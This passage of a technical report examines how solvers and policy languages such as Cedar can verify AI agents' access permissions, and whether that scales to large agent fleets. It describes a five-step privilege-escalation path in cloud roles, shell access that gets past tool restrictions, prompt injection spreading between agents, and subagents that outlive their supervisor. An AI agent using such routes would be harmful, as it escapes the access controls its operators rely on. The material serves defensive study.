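A formula usually represents a tool by its name. If an OpenClaw agent has exec but not the file-writing tools, a solver will correctly prove that the agent can never call those tools, although it can still write files through exec.

The analyst can model exec as permission to do everything its operating-system account can do. The solver then won't prove a restriction that a shell command could bypass, but it will return a counterexample for almost every restriction on an agent that has exec. The practical remedy is to confine the shell in a sandbox and include the sandbox's limits in the formula.

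#### Sequences of requests

The queries so far, like E and I, cover single requests, not sequences. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents that tracks what has already happened. A user specifies the policy, a starting state and a bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent's context. The verifier then tries to prove that no sequence of actions, however long, leads from the starting state to the bad one, or searches for a sequence that does.

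The verifier's search is limited, so it may end without an answer. The policy in Tether's experiments has 24 rules, plus many allow lists and exemptions for particular file paths. A user can describe a bad state much more briefly, so that description is easier to review than the rules. But the verifier checks only the bad states that somebody has thought to describe.

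## Who states the intended access

A solver can prove that a policy matches a statement of intent, but somebody has to supply that statement, and the proof is no help if the statement is wrong. The statement for invoice-bot took one line, which limited the intended actions to read, search and pay. A policy that depends on networks, customer accounts and exceptions needs a longer one. People can write the statement themselves, judge a list of access that software has worked out, or have a language model derive the statement from written instructions.

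### People write the statement

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, reports that Zelkova's early users had to work out which criteria mattered, express them in Zelkova's query language and interpret the results. Amazon offered templates that customers could fill in, but only some advanced users wrote their own queries.

Stating the intended access also brings little benefit, because whoever writes the statement gets only a yes or a no, and neither answer shows whether the statement itself was right. The knowledge needed to write it is usually split between people. A finance manager may know exactly what invoice-bot is for but be unable to write a formula, and the solver specialist who can write it does not know what the finance department wants.

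Statements that suit nearly everyone are an exception, because Amazon can write one such as "strangers cannot read this bucket" once and check it for every customer. Custom checks in IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service built on Zelkova, also require little work from the user. According to AWS, a customer can list critical actions and check that a policy does not allow them. A customer can also check whether an edited policy grants anything the previous version did not. This comparison uses the old policy as the statement of intent, so it never flags an unintended permission that the old policy already granted.

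### Software lists the access and people judge it

Backes and colleagues replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" Software produces a short list of findings, and a person decides whether each one is intended, so they can recognise a fault without having to foresee it.

Their example is a policy with three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
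- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

Predicate abstraction groups the requests that the policy treats alike, because software cannot list every request. IPv6 alone has 2¹²⁸ possible addresses. The software collects the values that the policy mentions and puts everything else under "other". Here that produces nine groups, and a query to Zelkova determines whether the policy allows the requests in each one.

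| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | allow | allow | allow |
| Network B | allow | deny | deny |
| Other network | deny | allow | deny |

Reporting each allowed group would give five findings, which is more than a reader needs because the organisation makes no difference to requests from network A. Stratified predicate abstraction starts with the broadest description and divides it only where necessary. For each description, the software uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows at least one request that fits the description but no narrower one beneath it. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the software checks the narrower descriptions.

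1. The broadest description is "any network, any organisation". The narrower ones are network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2. A request that fits none of these four comes from another network and another organisation, and the policy denies it. The software moves on to the four.
2. The policy allows a request from network A and an unlisted organisation, so "network A" becomes a finding. It also allows a request from organisation 2 and an unlisted network, so "organisation 2" becomes a finding. Network B and organisation 1 fail the same test.
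3. Dividing network B and organisation 1 leaves only one combination that no finding covers yet, network B with organisation 1. The policy allows it, which makes the third finding.

Six queries have produced three findings: network A, organisation 2, and network B together with organisation 1.

Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the sets of requests that the findings describe, E the effective permissions, and I the intended permissions. The method guarantees that E ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ X₃. If a reviewer correctly judges that every request in X₁, X₂ and X₃ is intended, then E ⊆ I, so the policy contains no unintended permission.

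The method gives up some precision to keep the list short. The finding "organisation 2" includes requests from network B, even though the policy denies them. An exact finding would be "organisation 2, except from network B", but a list full of such exceptions is harder to judge. The overstatement can cause a false alarm but cannot hide an unintended permission. It can hide an unintended denial, because someone who wants organisation 2 to connect from network B would read the finding and believe that it can.

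Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from those in use and tested the method on the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. The software took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one of these policies. For 64% of the 165, it reported no more than a fifth of the possible findings. The evaluation did not measure whether people who read the findings judged them correctly, although the method depends on their doing so.

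### The zone of trust

IAM Access Analyzer has used this method since its launch in December 2019. It keeps the list short by reporting only access from outside a boundary that the customer chooses. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* calls this boundary the zone of trust, which is either one account or a whole organisation. AWS treats every principal inside the zone as trusted. If the zone is the whole organisation, the analyzer generates no finding when a company shares a storage bucket in one of its accounts with a role in another.

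That makes sense for catching data left open to strangers, but a company's agents normally run under the company's own roles, inside the zone. If the zone had been all of Capital One, this analysis would not have flagged the bank's firewall role. It also would not report that AgentCore's default roles let agents read one another's memories. The analysis examines only policies attached to resources, but an agent often gets its access from a policy attached to its role.

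A company can narrow the zone by putting its agents in one account and its data in another, then choosing the data account as the zone. Access by the agents then counts as external and produces a finding. However, AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the analyzer does not consider the roles or policies in an external account. If a bucket trusts the agents' whole account, as Photo trusted account 111, the finding identifies the account but not which agents can get in.

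In June 2025 AWS added a separate analysis of internal access. It checks the policies on roles and resources, along with the organisation's permission limits, and lists each role or user that can reach a chosen resource. A bank that selected its customer buckets would find the firewall's role on the list. But if several agents share a role, the finding shows only the role.

The customer has to select the resources to analyse and pay for each one. AWS supports internal analysis for storage buckets, tables and streams in its DynamoDB database, and snapshots of relational databases. It does not support analysis of an agent's ability to pay a supplier, run a program or start another agent. Organisations with more than 70,000 roles and users can't use internal analysis, and Cisco would exceed that limit if each of its 90,000 personal agents had its own role.

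Reviewers can archive a finding that describes intended access. The archive gradually becomes a record of intended access that nobody had to write in advance. If someone later changes the same party's permissions in the policy, the analyzer generates a new finding, so the old approval does not automatically cover the new access.

Access Analyzer can also generate a policy from an agent's activity logs. This treats past behaviour as the intended access, so the new policy includes any unintended permission that the agent has already used.

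### A language model translates written instructions

Many companies already have access rules in prose, written for employees or as instructions for an agent. Language models can quickly translate these into policy, and several systems pair the model with a solver that checks the result.

#### AutoCedar

AutoCedar, which Vatsa and colleagues first published in July 2026, builds the statement of intent before it writes any policy. A model reads the requirements and sorts them into ways to gain access and restrictions on access. A single word can cause a sorting error, such as "also" in "The producer may also download any track." The sentence could mean that producers get access in addition to band members, or that only a band member who is the producer gets it.

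The model then translates each requirement into one short condition in Cedar. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, ordinary software calculates two sets for each action. L contains the requests that the policy must allow, and U contains those that it may allow. The model writes a full policy P, and Cedar's solver-based analysis checks that, for each action,

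L ⊆ P ⊆ U

If P allows too much or too little, the model receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It has 20 attempts by default. When a requirement changes, only the affected conditions need new approval.

The researchers first tested the writing step alone, on 221 tasks that supplied the statement of intent. AutoCedar produced a passing policy for every task with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 when it wrote a policy once without feedback, 94 with the verifier's raw output as feedback, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

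In a harder test, the researchers constructed 200 cases and gave both methods a prose description of each, but not the correct policy. AutoCedar and direct generation used the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and the same schema. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation. A language model had written the descriptions from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most company documents, and AutoCedar may do worse on ordinary prose.

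The third test used existing requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. Both methods had to generate their own schemas, and the researchers tested the results with 316 requests.

| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the schema could express | 270 | 253 |
| Of these, correct decisions | 268 | 109 |

Most of the gap comes from the health records, where direct generation used such broad actions and generic resources that it decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. On the other two sets, it correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests its schema could express. Its main weakness there was that the schema could not express many of the requests.

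AutoCedar can miss unintended permissions because it calculates L and U only for actions that the requirements allow or restrict. Cedar denies any other action by default, but if the model's policy contains a rule that allows one, no check rejects that rule.

#### From agent instructions to Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to generate Cedar rules from an agent's system prompt, its tool descriptions and any policy documents. One model writes the rules. Cedar's own tools then check for syntax errors, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether the rules match the source text.

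Mondl and colleagues tested their method on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that handle medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had already written one with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. With the hand-coded rules active, no run violated any of the 23. Mondl and colleagues replayed those runs through their Cedar policy, which blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 with adversarial prompts. They attribute the difference to their policy's broader coverage of the 88 rules.

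However, the block rate is a poor measure of success. Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a policy that forbade every change would have blocked only one more. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. A live agent might have done so after a refusal and finished its task, but a replay cannot show this. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not whether the agents could still complete their tasks, and they had no independently written correct policy to compare with theirs.

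The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy constraints from the code of an existing server, so some of the rules did not come from prose. Four of the policy document's eight sections produced no Cedar rules because they cover matters such as how the agent presents itself, which a policy engine cannot decide from a tool call.

The published policy set works as a deny list because its first rule permits every action and the other rules restrict that permission.

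#### What AgentCore offers

Amazon sells a similar translation service, which AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced on 3 March 2026. A customer describes the rules in plain English, and the service turns them into Cedar policies for a gateway between the agents and their tools. The output does not take effect automatically. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service produces options that the user should review and turn into policies within seven days.

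Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway refuses every tool call that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes automatic checks that confirm each rule refers to real tools and inputs, and that look for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. When the customer attaches the policies, another check looks for conflicts and redundant rules across the whole set. None of these checks uses a statement of the intended access, so none can show that a grant that looks sensible was unwanted.

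Dogwood extends Cedar with rules that can also depend on what an agent did earlier (InfoQ, August 2026). AgentCore now translates prose into Dogwood too. It splits a document into single rules, sets aside those Dogwood cannot express, translates the rest and returns each policy beside its source sentence. For example, it would set aside a rule to act in the customer's best interest, because that rule names no action to allow or deny. AWS acknowledges in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

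Translating a sentence into a rule can change its meaning, as one of Amazon's own examples shows. The sentence forbids an agent to start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. The service translates this into a rule that *permits* a transfer after verification. The effect is the same if no other rule permits transfers. But Dogwood combines rules by union, so if another department's rule permits transfers without verification, the translated rule doesn't block them. A "forbid" rule with an exception would hold whatever other rules existed, and the service used that form for a similar sentence about large refunds. Both translations are valid and refer only to real tools.

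### When one model writes both sides

If a model writes both the policy and the statement of intent, it can make the same mistake in each, and the check will pass. Let S be the stated intent. A proof that P ⊆ S implies

P − I ⊆ S − I

Any excess access in the policy must therefore also be in the statement. The proof does not show that the statement is free of unintended permissions, so reviewers have to check the statement for them instead of the policy.

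In AutoCedar's test with 200 hidden policies, three runs did not finish. The other 197 policies passed all their checks, yet 19 of them were wrong, and all 19 errors came from the statement of intent. In 17 of those cases, L contained requests that the correct policy denies, so AutoCedar's check would have rejected the correct policy and required one with excess access. In the medical test, GPT-5.2 drafted the 88 rules that served as the statement of intent.

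Building the statement separately can still remove many errors, even when the same model does all the writing. AutoCedar got 46 more cases right than direct generation. About one in ten of its completed policies was still wrong, which is too many for an agent that can move money, but a company that would otherwise accept the model's first draft is better off with this approach.

Another response is to use a different reviewer. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of misreadings, both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. AutoCedar can bring in a reviewer from another model family when a dispute persists. Mondl and colleagues used one Gemini model to write and another to judge, and these probably miss more of the same errors than models from different companies would.

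Human review is a more convincing remedy for this circularity, especially when the reviewer sees one sentence and its translation at a time. However, Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. In a smaller study, 14 people compared pieces of AutoCedar's policies with directly generated ones and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But choosing the better of two policies is easier than noticing a mistake in one. A reviewer who approves sentences one by one may also not notice that a sentence is missing.

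The list of findings is a further check because a solver can derive it from the finished policy without using the model's interpretation of the requirements. If the model misread a sentence and granted too much access, the excess appears on the list, provided the analysis covers that kind of access. Whoever reads the list still has to recognise the excess as wrong.

### Invoice-bot's exec permission

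Suppose the company runs invoice-bot on a product that uses nearest mention, which gives the agent {read, search, pay, exec}.

Whether a written statement of intended access would reveal exec depends on who writes it. The finance department or the security team would list read, search and pay, and the solver would return exec. The developer, who added exec on purpose, would probably include it, and the solver would then find nothing wrong. The company's global file already serves as a partial statement because it denies exec. A query for actions that the global file denies but the agent's final policy allows returns exec without anyone writing a new statement. In a larger fleet, the same query would also return overrides that the security team had accepted.

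A list of findings would have four entries, and a security reviewer would almost certainly notice exec among them. IAM Access Analyzer would not produce that list, because invoice-bot is inside the zone of trust and the internal analysis does not cover running programs on a server. A search for unused permissions would not flag exec if the script runs regularly, and a policy generated from the agent's logs would still allow it.

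Translation by a language model gives different results in different systems. Suppose the finance department's instructions describe reading, searching and paying, but never mention running programs. AgentCore denies whatever no rule permits, so a faithful translation leaves exec out. AutoCedar's policy would probably leave it out too, but if a rule did allow exec, AutoCedar's check would not flag it. In Mondl and colleagues' published policy set, the opening rule would permit exec, and no other rule would block it.

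A good translation produces a new policy without exec, but it does not show that the current policy is wrong. The company can find the error by comparing the two policies with a solver before it switches. Exec will be the only action that the old policy allows and the new one does not. Otherwise, the company will discover the difference when the script that converts scanned invoices stops working.

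## Whether formal analysis scales to large fleets of agents

Checking invoice-bot takes one short query, because there is one agent with five possible actions. A company with thousands of agents has to repeat such checks for each of them, and again whenever a policy layer changes. The case that solvers can cope with this rests on five premises:

1. A single query takes little time.
2. The number of queries stays manageable.
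3. Permissions do not change through chains of actions.
4. All the relevant rules are in policies that a solver can analyse.
5. People can act on the findings.

The premises about computing time have good support. The other three hold only under restrictions that many organisations do not yet meet.

### Single queries are cheap

Amazon has published timings by Barnett and colleagues for IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the tool that analyses several AWS policies together. In a random sample of one million requests, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% of responses took no more than 349 milliseconds. A single request can determine whether a particular role has any kind of access to a particular storage bucket.

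Analysing several policies together adds little time. One of Amazon's security tools had used its own shortcuts to merge policies before sending them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of that tool's requests, the new analyser returned the same results and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average.

Amazon's solver queries about access policies grew from a thousand a day to a billion a day in the five years to 2022.

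However, some queries may never finish even when the median is low. Amazon required its solvers to answer within 30 seconds. If none did, the analysis treated the storage bucket as public because it could not prove otherwise. An AWS feature that blocks public access could then lock out the bucket's legitimate users, even though nobody had changed its policy. Smart locks also depended on these checks, so a timeout could in principle lock people out of their homes.

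Upgrading a solver can cause such timeouts. When Amazon tested a newer version of one solver, the new version answered some queries that the old one could not, but timed out on others that the old one could answer. Amazon fixed the fault it found and ran both versions side by side instead of replacing the old one. Reordering a formula's clauses and renaming its variables does not change its meaning, but when engineers did this, run times varied and some queries timed out.

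A timeout does less harm in an audit of agents because it leaves a question unanswered but doesn't lock anyone out. The company can then give the query more time or simplify the policy.

### The number of queries stays manageable

Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and 50 protected resources, such as a payment system and a customer database. It runs one query for each agent and resource:

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 queries

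500,000 × 0.182 seconds = 91,000 seconds, or about 25 hours

With 100 parallel processes, the check takes about 15 minutes. Amazon's analyser handles about two million requests a week, so half a million is well within its normal load.

This estimate assumes that an agent platform's policies take as long to analyse as AWS's, but they could be easier or harder. Amazon also took its timings with an analyser that its engineers had tuned for years. Multiplying by the median understates the total if a few queries are very slow. A more pessimistic calculation assumes that 99% of the queries take 349 milliseconds and the rest run for 30 seconds before timing out. The total is then about 90 hours on one worker, or 54 minutes on 100, so a company with enough workers could still run the queries overnight.

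The number of queries grows much faster if the company wants to know which agents can read one another's memories or start one another. Each of the 10,000 agents could affect any of the 10,000, which makes 100 million ordered pairs. Cisco's 90,000 personal agents would make 8.1 billion pairs.

| Check | Queries | One worker | 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents, 50 resources | 500,000 | 25 hours | 15 minutes |
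| All pairs of 10,000 agents | 100 million | 211 days | 2 days |
| 90,000 agents, 50 resources | 4.5 million | 9.5 days | 2.3 hours |
| All pairs of 90,000 agents | 8.1 billion | 47 years | 171 days |

#### Shared templates

Few companies will write 10,000 different policies. If all the agents from one template have the same permissions, one check covers them all. Microsoft Entra allows up to 250 agents per blueprint in a tenant, so 10,000 agents need at least 40 blueprints. With 40 blueprints, the resource check shrinks to 2,000 queries, which take about 6 minutes on one worker, and the pair check to 1,600 queries, which take about 5 minutes.

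Per-agent overrides reduce this saving. If 500 of the agents each have a different override, the company has 540 distinct policies to check. The resource check then takes 82 minutes on one worker and the pair check about 15 hours. Checking time therefore depends more on the number of distinct policies than on the number of agents.

#### Rechecking after an edit

After an edit, a company only has to repeat the queries that the edit affects. Changing one agent's override requires rechecking that agent's 50 resource queries, which takes about 9 seconds. Editing a layer that 250 agents share requires rechecking 12,500 queries, which takes 38 minutes on one worker.

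An edit to the global default affects all 500,000 agents. Each earlier proof was about a formula that combined all of an agent's layers, including the global one, so the old formulas no longer describe any agent after the edit. Barnett and colleagues' analyser saves some work by storing its translations of individual policies, but the solver still has to check each new combination.

The company can shorten the recheck by first comparing the old and new global layers. If the edit only removes allows or adds denies, no agent can gain a permission under any of the four combining rules. Earlier proofs that E − I is empty remain valid, so the company only needs to repeat the search for wrongly blocked requests (I − E). If the edit adds a permission, the company has to recheck every distinct policy, but it can query only the actions that changed.

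### Permissions do not change through chains of actions

The queries so far examine permissions at one moment. But an agent may be able to create another agent, edit a policy or pass on a right, and each of these actions can make new actions possible. To find out whether the agent could ever run exec, an analyst must consider sequences of actions, of which there may be infinitely many.

#### The 1976 result

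Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present, then changes the matrix through one or more operations, such as adding a right or creating a subject.

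A system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether it is safe.

Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and a right that the subject holds over itself records the symbol there.
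2. Another right marks the machine's position and its current state.
3. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
4. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject.
5. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

No algorithm can always decide whether a given right will appear. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

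The proof relies on creating subjects to supply the endless tape. Without create commands, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, as hard as wildcards in AWS policies. A real system can hold only so many agents, which also makes the question decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues warned that such a limit does not make it easy.

The problem is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is, and supplied a corrected proof. The restriction is too severe for most real systems, since a command could not both create a file and make someone its owner. Jones, Lipton and Snyder gave a more useful example, also in 1976, by describing a specific system. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, safety in their system can be decided in time proportional to its size.

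Harrison and colleagues concluded that people who verify operating systems should work on restricted or individual cases, and the same advice suits agent platforms. If agents can create other agents and give them rights under arbitrary rules, no general method will always produce an answer, but a designer can choose rules that are easier to analyse.

#### Searching for multi-step attacks

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) presents a tool that searches for harmful sequences of actions in AWS. Model checking explores the states a system can reach and looks for a path to a forbidden one.

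In their main example, an administrator role in department 2 can create and change roles in its own department, but cannot change itself. A storage bucket called "classified" lets only roles in department 1 read its files. An intruder who controls the administrator role can still read them in five steps:

1. Create a new role in department 2.
2. Give the new role full control of storage.
3. Take on the new role.
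4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

A query about current permissions would correctly show that the administrator cannot read the bucket. The fault appears only when the analysis includes how each action affects later ones.

Shevrin and Margalit tested the speed of their tool on data from a large financial institution, to which they added faults. In single accounts with 200 to 700 roles, policies and similar items, the tool found attacks of up to five steps in under 40 seconds. Finding a two-step attack took 26 seconds among 5 accounts and 389 seconds among 80, roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. This speed depended on replacing text patterns with yes-or-no variables. When the solver processed text directly, it exceeded the 20-minute limit with 20 or more accounts.

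The tool can find an attack but cannot prove that none exists, because it searches only up to a chosen number of steps and omits the part of the algorithm that could prove longer sequences safe. It also covers only the AWS actions in its model. A similar tool for agents would need a model of every action that starts, steers or reconfigures another agent.

#### Delegation that can only narrow

Designers can avoid much of this search by ensuring that permissions never grow as they pass from one agent to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) presents such a rule. The chain starts with a person, p₀, and each agent pᵢ receives only the permissions that both its delegator's scope and its own role allow:

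S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ∩ role(pᵢ)

The restrict-only property also applies to a chain of agents, so S(pₙ) ⊆ S(p₀) however long the chain becomes. If a solver proves that the person at the start cannot delegate exec, no agent further down can have it through that chain, including agents that do not exist yet. The design also limits the chain's depth, irreversible effects and computing cost, and agents cannot raise these limits.

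The drawback is that a coordinator has to hold every permission its subagents need. This weakens least privilege at the top of the chain, where one successful prompt injection could do the most damage.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proves a related guarantee for its own delegation system. An agent can access a resource only if some person has permission to access it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations links that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session whose scope covers the resource. Revoking a delegation in that chain ends the agent's access unless another valid chain supports it.

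The guarantee covers each permission separately. An agent that serves both Ana and Ben might read a file with Ana's permission and send it outside the company with Ben's, although neither of them is allowed to do both. To prevent this, the system would also have to tie each session to one person or track where the data goes.

Narrowing is not yet standard practice, and Surapani and colleagues describe it as an idea shared by a few early sources. They also explain that a chain can lose track of the original authority if a coordinator passes on only a summary of the task and the subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) concludes that no widely deployed authorization system completely solves delegation between autonomous agents.

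*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents may keep running after their supervisor is terminated. An analysis that starts from active supervisors will miss these subagents, even if their permissions are still valid.

#### Predicting agents and limiting them

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent that can ask a computer to run any program will run a dangerous one. In their construction, the agent runs a harmless program first and starts the dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. An algorithm would therefore have to predict whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no algorithm can always do. With limits on memory and running time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

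But permission analysis does not have to predict what an agent will do. If invoice-bot cannot run programs, it cannot start the dangerous one, whatever the model outputs. If it can run programs, the analyst treats exec as permission to do anything its sandbox allows. The result is therefore a serious obstacle to certifying an agent's behaviour, but not to proving a limit on its permissions.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations without simulating the agents. His method draws a graph in which an arrow from one agent to another means the first may influence the second. An arrow requires either a resource that the first can write and the second can read, or the ability to exchange messages. Exchanging messages allows arrows in both directions, because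 a reply can also contain injected instructions. The method keeps only arrows whose risk score reaches a threshold the company sets.

Following arrows through a graph is much faster than exploring every sequence of actions, so the method should cope with thousands of agents. But it may report too many connections. If most of a company's agents share a messaging system, almost every agent may appear to influence every other. Raising the threshold shortens the list of connections but may leave out a real danger. Parisel demonstrates the method on an illustrative company, not a real fleet.

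*FAVA* (2026) uses the solver to check only whether protected data can reach a forbidden destination. Its guarantee applies to a finite graph and a fixed translation of the policies. An organisation whose agents create other agents would have to update the graph and repeat the check as the fleet changed.

### All the relevant rules are in analysable policies

Many rules for agents are stored where a solver cannot read them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems, then examined five commercial agents, which tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. In these guardrails, a model judges whether an action is acceptable, and nobody can translate its judgement into an exact formula for a solver to check.

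A proof can remain valid even if the analysis omits some rules. Suppose invoice-bot's prompt tells it never to pay a new supplier, but its policies permit such payments. If the analyst ignores the prompt, the solver reports the payments as possible. That is the right answer for security purposes, because the model may disobey the prompt. Omitting the prompt also cannot hide a permission, because a prompt cannot grant one that the policies deny.

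Leaving another vendor's authorization engine out of the analysis is riskier. The effect depends on how the engines are connected. If a request has to pass both engines, the effective permissions are E₁ ∩ E₂, and analysing either one alone gives a safe upper limit. If the agent can reach the same resource through either engine, the effective permissions are E₁ ∪ E₂, and a proof about one engine does not cover what the other allows. For example, a company might prove that invoice-bot cannot read payroll files through its storage account, while a connector to its office software still lets the bot read them.

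Formal analysis also requires an accurate model of each engine. Barnett and colleagues could test their model against the private code of AWS's engine, but a customer that uses several closed products usually has only the documentation and whatever tests it can run from outside.

#### Rules about earlier actions

A rule may depend on what has already happened, such as "pay only after a person has approved the invoice". Cedar does not track earlier requests, which Mondl and colleagues identify as a gap for agents whose work depends on the order of actions. Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar, can express such rules, but analysing them exactly takes more work.

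The analysis in *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent policies that depend on history, suits only small workflows because it visits every branch of the tree of possible events. Its running time rose sharply between six and eight events. If ten events are possible at each step, for example, there are a million sequences of six events and 100 million sequences of eight.

An analyst can avoid the growth by assuming that every required approval has already happened and that every rule that might block the request has lapsed. One ordinary query then gives an upper limit on the agent's permissions. But because the query assumes approval, its result will include the payment and cannot show whether the approval rule works.

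#### What the agent learns from permitted data

Some systems allow a request but hide part of the answer. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that two policies can allow the same requests and still return different fields, so a query about permitted requests would show them as equivalent. Static analysis also cannot determine whether a pattern for masking secrets catches all of them, or what an agent could infer from the remaining data.

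### People can act on the findings

A solver can produce findings much faster than people can review them. Suppose one in ten of the 500,000 resource checks finds access that someone has to review, and each review takes one minute. The solver would finish the checks in about 15 minutes on 100 workers, but one person would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to review the findings.

Excess access is common enough to make a backlog of unused permissions likely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. It also cites a vendor's finding that identities in several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. If agents are similar, nearly every agent in the fleet will have unused permissions to list.

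Shared templates help human reviewers even more than they help solvers. With 40 templates and the same assumptions, the reviewer can get through all 200 findings in less than four hours. Correcting one template can also fix 250 agents.

Shevrin and Margalit provide some evidence that people can use the results. A security team at the financial institution ran 141 searches on accounts that were not yet in production, and 99 of them found at least one path to the target. The researchers estimated that about half the findings needed fixing. This is a high rate of useful findings, but the estimate is their own and assumes that every path of two or more steps was a real problem. Changing a single policy was usually enough to remove most paths to a given target.

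One fault came from a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account. It still contained the old account's number, so a deny rule had no effect on the role it was supposed to restrict. A reviewer could easily miss this because the rule looks correct and the role has the same name in both accounts.

#### The case against formal methods

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the fwd:cloudsec conference, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for analysing AWS policies. The speaker, a UCLA student researcher, had built a simplified version of Zelkova. He also argued that verification is only as strong as its specification, and that Zelkova's way of comparing two policies makes broad specifications hard to write. He still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools, provided they were realistic about the benefits.

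The incidents give this argument some support, because text searches or simple lists of broad grants could have found the faulty roles at AgentCore and Capital One without a proof. A small company that uses one product and a few templates can probably find most of its serious faults this way.

In *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, published on All Things Distributed, Amazon argues for proof because it covers all requests, unlike heuristics, pattern matching and simulation. This can matter in cases like the two-department example, where a search for obviously dangerous grants might have passed the administrator role because it did not have full access and a rule explicitly stopped it from changing itself. Shevrin and Margalit report that their tool found real faults that other tools and human reviewers could not detect.

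That reply does not solve the problem of writing a specification, but comparing two versions of a policy doesn't require one. The comparison is most valuable for shared layers. When an edit to the global default reaches 10,000 agents, nobody can inspect them all by hand, and a sample could easily miss the few with unusual overrides. A sensible company would use text searches to find broad grants quickly and save the solver for shared layers and rules that interact.

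### No published test of a real fleet

No published study appears to have tested formal analysis on the policies of a real agent fleet in one organisation. The closest studies examine single policies, collections of unrelated programs, artificial data or cloud accounts.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) analysed a customer-service policy with eight capabilities and a banking policy with eleven. Even at this size, the analysis revealed that the customer-service agent could never delete a customer record because two rules about the action conflicted. But eleven capabilities form only 55 pairs, so the test provides little evidence about whether the analysis scales to thousands of agents.

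*Agentproof* (2026) checks workflow graphs, which show the possible order of an agent's steps. It checked an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes in about 105 milliseconds, but the real workflows in its collection had only 5 to 12 nodes. *AgentFlow* (2026) analysed a larger real sample of thousands of agent programs, taking a median of 14 seconds for each. It maps the dependencies within each program, but the programs do not share one organisation's policy layers.

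Ibrahim and Li modelled up to 500 agents and 1,000 users with artificial data. The median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest tests, however, the average check took more than twice as long as it did without agents, which suggests that a minority of checks were much slower. Each check decided a single request and did not prove anything about all possible requests.

| Work | What it tested | Largest test | Time |
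|---|---|---|---|
| *AGENTCAP* | Policies for single agents | 11 capabilities | Not reported for the analysis |
| *Agentproof* | Artificial workflow graphs | 5,000 nodes | 105 milliseconds |
| *AgentFlow* | Real programs from many projects | Thousands of programs | Median of 14 seconds each |
| Ibrahim and Li | Artificial delegation data | 500 agents | Median under 7 milliseconds per check |
| Shevrin and Margalit | Real cloud accounts with added faults | 80 accounts | 389 seconds |
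| Barnett and colleagues | Real requests from Amazon's services | One million requests | Median of 182 milliseconds each |

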